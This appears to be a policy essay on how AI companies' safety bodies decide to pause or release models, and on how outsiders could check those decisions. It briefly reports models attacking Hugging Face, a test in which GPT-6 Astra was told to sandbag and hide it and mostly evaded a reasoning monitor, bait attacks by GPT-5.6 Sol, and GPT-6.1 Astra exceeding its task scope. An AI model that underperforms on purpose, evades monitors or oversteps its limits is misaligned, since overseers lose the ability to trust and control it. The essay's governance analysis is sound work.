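To resist capture from every side, a safety body needs members chosen by more than one group. In a five-member trust, for example, the sitting trustees could elect two members, outside scientific institutions two, and long-term shareholders one. No group would then choose a majority, so anyone trying to capture the trust would have to win over at least two of the groups. However, the trust would be more divided, and its members might act as delegates for whoever chose them.

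Terms matter as much as appointments. If each of the five members served a single five-year term and one left each year, replacing a majority would take three years. Members would not face re-election and could not lose their seats for an unpopular vote or a mistaken judgement, though a court could remove them for misconduct. However, AI changes quickly, and a member's technical knowledge could be out of date well before the term ends.

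The body's power should be strong but narrow. It could delay a release, restrict a model's use and demand evidence, but not set prices, take political positions or run the company. These limits would have kept the Ben & Jerry's directors out of their dispute. They would also stop the body from replacing a chief executive who kept misleading it, so another body would need that power and a duty to hear the evidence.

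Investors could keep the power to remove a safety trust, but the people the trust oversees should not control that power. One version would require 85% of the votes of stockholders who are neither founders nor employees, followed by six months' public notice during which any pause stays in force. Investors could then remove a reckless trust, but not in time to save a particular launch from a pause. Six months might be too slow if the trust did something ruinous, so a court would have to be able to step in sooner.

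Finally, someone outside the company needs the right to enforce the rules. OpenAI has made commitments to two state attorneys general, who do not depend on its share price. The designers of Anthropic's trust named no equivalent party. But attorneys general are politicians or political appointees, and they can bring their own pressures. It would be safer to let them enforce only the body's procedures and to leave the decision about each model to the body's members.

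## What outsiders can learn about how a decision was taken

An attorney general can enforce a safety body's procedures only if someone recorded what the body did. Most of the details of Sam Altman's 2023 dismissal became public more than two years later, through a lawsuit. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI made three large decisions to restrict, pause or release a model. The public can learn a lot about the models, but much less about who decided, who recused themselves or how anyone voted.

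### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability, which outsiders could partly check. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

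The procedure is harder to check. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would normally have made the decision. Two executives who agree don't need to hold a vote, so there may be no vote to record. A trustee could have argued for or against the restriction without leaving a public record.

A limited release also raises a conflict of interest that a complete halt does not, because somebody has to choose which organisations get the model. A director whose own business is on the list, or just missed it, has a stake in that choice. An outsider checking for this conflict would need to know who drew up the list and whether anyone recused themselves.

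### OpenAI's training pause

OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 consisted of several pauses. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted on 28 August.

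Meanwhile OpenAI was assessing the unreleased GPT-6 Astra, and on 7 August it determined that the model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, four days after the large run restarted, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

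The reason for the pause is less clear than the dates. OpenAI's post cites both the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. But the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini also noted that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level.

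The reason for the pause affects who had the power to end it. If the framework required the pause, somebody had to judge that Astra might have crossed the threshold, and later that the safeguards were good enough to continue. If the pause was voluntary, managers could end it whenever they liked. OpenAI wrote "we" throughout and did not identify who ordered or lifted the pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained the decision to reporters, but that doesn't show that he made it. The agreements with California and Delaware mention only the Safety and Security Committee's (SSC's) power to halt a release, so managers probably made the decisions about training.

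OpenAI did publish one precise rule for its staff. When automated monitoring detects that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. This favours safety because a disagreement or a slow investigation leads to a pause. The rule would be stronger if OpenAI had also said whose view prevails when the teams disagree and who may restart the work.

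### The release of Astra

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, it also published a *Safety overview* (2026), which lists seven important things to know about the launch, all about the model and its safeguards. The longer *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) partly explains who decided. An internal Safeguards Report, which OpenAI has published only in summary, informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and "OpenAI leadership's determination" that the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch.

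"Leadership" could mean Altman, his designated alternative or a group of executives. That account of the decision includes no record of a vote and no mention of the SSC, which had the power to stop the launch. The committee may well have reviewed Astra, because company leaders are supposed to brief it on major releases. But outsiders cannot tell from the account whether the committee approved the model, raised no objection or failed to agree.

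The committee had four members in late 2025, according to Fortune (2025): Zico Kolter and three others who also sat on OpenAI's commercial board. If it still had four at the launch, a two-to-two split was a realistic possibility, and it is not publicly known whether a tie would have blocked the release. Paul Christiano could not have broken a tie, because the Foundation announced his appointment six days after the launch. If Adam D'Angelo was still a member, the committee should have considered whether his business, Quora, gave him a conflict of interest.

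Members could have disagreed about the evidence. In one test, OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably would not reliably catch such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had limited time and could not complete some of its planned tests of how easily people could monitor Astra.

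Other results favoured release. Astra made no attempt to cheat in a test based on the Hugging Face attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the bait in 55% of the hardest cases. The evidence was mixed enough that a sensible member could have voted either way, so a unanimous decision would mean something different from a narrow one, but the public doesn't know which it was.

Without the date of the recommendation, readers also can't tell whether the Safety Advisory Group saw the final test results before making it. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient and that its own testers were carrying out a new wave of attacks. Two days later, the system card reported that OpenAI had performed new rounds of this testing.

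OpenAI could record the release decision in the system card's public change log, listing the body that made it, the date, the number of members present, any recusals and the vote. The log already has dated entries, including one showing that the company corrected some health-test scores on 22 September.

Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. This reason is more useful than a general reference to safety because outsiders can compare it with the next release. To judge whether OpenAI applies its bar consistently, they would also need to know who applied it each time.

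### California's SB 53

Stelling and colleagues concluded that without binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether AI companies' practices are adequate. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has made some commitments binding since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

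These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model, and which governance practices ensure that it carries out these processes. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the company to name who made the decision, or to set quorum or recusal rules for them.

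SB 53 contains one conflict-of-interest rule, which applies only to staff reports made under its whistleblower protections. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They do not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it.

Only California's attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. Companies can be penalised for breaking their own frameworks. If OpenAI's framework required the SSC to approve each major release with at least three members present who had no conflict of interest, California could penalise the company for releasing a model without that approval. OpenAI could still remove the rule, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

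This also gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since they cannot break a rule they have not written. The penalty is unlikely to change that, because Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $1 million every eight minutes. An investigation could harm a company's reputation more than the fine would harm its finances, but only if the framework is specific enough for investigators to find a breach.

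### The European code of practice

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring serious risks, and for checking that the whole system works. One way to comply is to give oversight to a board committee or another suitable independent body, and monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development.

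That last condition requires independence within the company. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could meet it if the job is separate from building models, but a chief executive could hardly meet it. However, the condition applies to monitoring and does not stop the chief executive from making the final decision to release.

The code also requires a report on each model that poses serious risks, explaining how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders' input informed the decision. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code, so the European Commission's AI Office may receive a fuller account of a decision like Astra's than the public does. Companies must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, in case the office asks for them. The code has no quorum or recusal rule for individual decisions, so an account could satisfy the code without mentioning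 that half the committee had a financial stake.

Signing the code is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is mandatory. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a much larger threat than California's. But most of the reports stay with the AI Office. Companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks, so the public must rely on European officials to notice a weak procedure.

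### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

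An internal safety team might have no power to stop a release. An outside auditor may not be fully independent, because it may want to keep the client or sell it other services. The January standards could address both problems by requiring companies to record who can stop a release and to limit the auditor's other work for them.

| | SB 53 | EU code | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-makers | Company describes its governance but need not name who decided | Company assigns roles and explains how it decided | Internal safety teams, whose powers may depend on the January standards |
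| Independence | Company discloses outside evaluators' role | Monitoring separate from product development | Outside auditors |
| Conflict rules | Only for staff reports that accuse an officer or director | No recusal rule for individual decisions | Could come in the January standards |
| Quorum | None | None | Could come in the January standards |
| Records | Unredacted versions of published documents, for five years | Key decisions, available to the AI Office | Likely to depend on the auditors' task |
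| Enforcement | California's attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Act | Voluntary |

The accord itself sets no penalty for breaking it. A company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the commitments might face a claim that it had deceived customers, but this would be a slow and uncertain way to enforce a quorum.

### What stockholders can inspect

Delaware law also lets a stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, inspect the minutes of board and committee meetings and the questionnaires in which directors and officers disclose their ties. Now that Anthropic is listed, anyone who buys its shares can try to use this right, although the company can require them to keep what they find confidential.

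Stockholders' right to inspect board minutes covers only some of the bodies that can pause or restrict models. If Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide without the board, there may be no minutes to inspect. The right doesn't cover the trust's own minutes, because they are not board minutes. The SSC belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit without stockholders, so investors in the commercial company have no similar claim to the committee's records. The attorneys general of California and Delaware are better placed to ask for those records.

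### Making procedure checkable without revealing secrets

The simplest step is to publish each body's charter, including its members, powers, quorum, recusal rule, voting threshold and default outcome. None of this would help someone steal a model or build a weapon. Outsiders could use the charter to check a company's claims. If the SSC's charter set a quorum of three and two of its four members had publicly known conflicts, anyone could ask how it had reached a quorum to approve a release. But a charter alone doesn't show whether the body followed its rules.

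A company could give its minutes to an outside auditor within a few days of each decision to show what happened. The auditor would check the attendance, the rulings on conflicts of interest and the vote against the charter, then publish a short statement on whether the body had followed its rules. Test results and security details would stay confidential. The auditor should report to the independent directors, and managers should have no power to choose or dismiss it.

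After a model has caused harm, a company might be tempted to rewrite the minutes in its own favor. It could make such changes detectable by publishing a cryptographic hash of the minutes on the day of the decision. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing a single word produces a different string. The hash of a long document reveals practically nothing about its contents. The auditor can later use the hash to confirm that the minutes are unchanged, but not that they were accurate.

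Companies could also publish yearly counts of decisions, recusals, waivers, dissents and meetings that failed for lack of a quorum. Suppose a committee of five makes 12 decisions in a year, and each member independently has a 5% chance of dissenting from each one. The chance of a year without dissent is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. A committee that reported no dissents for several years would deserve a closer look. The members might be too deferential, or they might settle disagreements before voting, and the auditor's copy of the minutes could help show which.

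Published counts of dissents and recusals are easy to misread, and members who know that outsiders will see them may dissent for show. In a small committee, the counts can also reveal who dissented. If four members vote on a famous model and the company reports one dissent, colleagues and journalists will soon guess whose it was. A yearly total protects members better than a figure for each release, but it can hide a pattern, such as the same cautious director having to step aside every time. The auditor should therefore see the figures for each member.

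Minutes and counts depend on the honesty of the people who write them, so staff need a safe way to report that a recused executive kept lobbying or that a meeting never took place. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the attorney general, among others, about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An assistant who took the minutes might not be covered, and a broken recusal rule might not be reportable unless the rule was in the company's published framework. Companies could close these gaps by protecting anyone who reports a breach of the charter to the auditor.

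Publishing the charter should come first among the four measures, because auditors and staff need written rules to check conduct against. Lodging the minutes would add the most new information about a decision like the release of Astra. The counts are useful mainly over several years, and protected reporting is most useful when somebody is hiding something.

### Whether publicity makes members guarded

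The main objection to these measures is that people speak less freely when they expect outsiders to read their remarks. A director may hesitate to call a safeguard inadequate if a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the remark after an accident. Members may settle the matter in private phone calls instead of debating it in the formal meeting, where it would be minuted. The committee would then make worse decisions, even though it looked more accountable.

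Some of the best evidence on how publishing a committee's discussions affects them comes from the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee. Until 1993, most of its members did not know that the staff kept transcripts of their discussions. The committee then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) found that members afterwards became less willing to voice disagreement with the chair's proposals.

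Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) also found signs of conformity in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, a computer analysis of the same transcripts. But less experienced members also prepared more thoroughly once they knew people would read their words, covering more topics and citing more data. The paper concludes that the gain in preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity. The balance could be different for a safety committee, whose directors must judge a model in a week, than for economists who meet eight times a year.

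These measures do not require a transcript, so members could still argue freely. The minutes would need to record only who attended, who stepped aside, what evidence members had, how they voted and the main reasons on each side. The Federal Reserve already publishes its members' votes by name after each meeting, and some members still dissent. A written record can also help a cautious member, who can point to it later if the company claims that everyone agreed.

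In a lawsuit, a court can still order a company to hand over minutes meant only for an auditor, so some members will be guarded however the company stores its records. But the emails and notes they already write carry the same risk, and brief, accurate minutes would add fairly little to it.

A company could publish how each member voted after a delay of, say, two years. By then software makers should have fixed most of the flaws that a model like Astra found, and disclosure could no longer affect the launch. A shorter delay would be better for a body whose members serve one-year terms, such as Anthropic's trust, because with a two-year delay a trustee could serve two full terms before anyone outside saw how they had voted.
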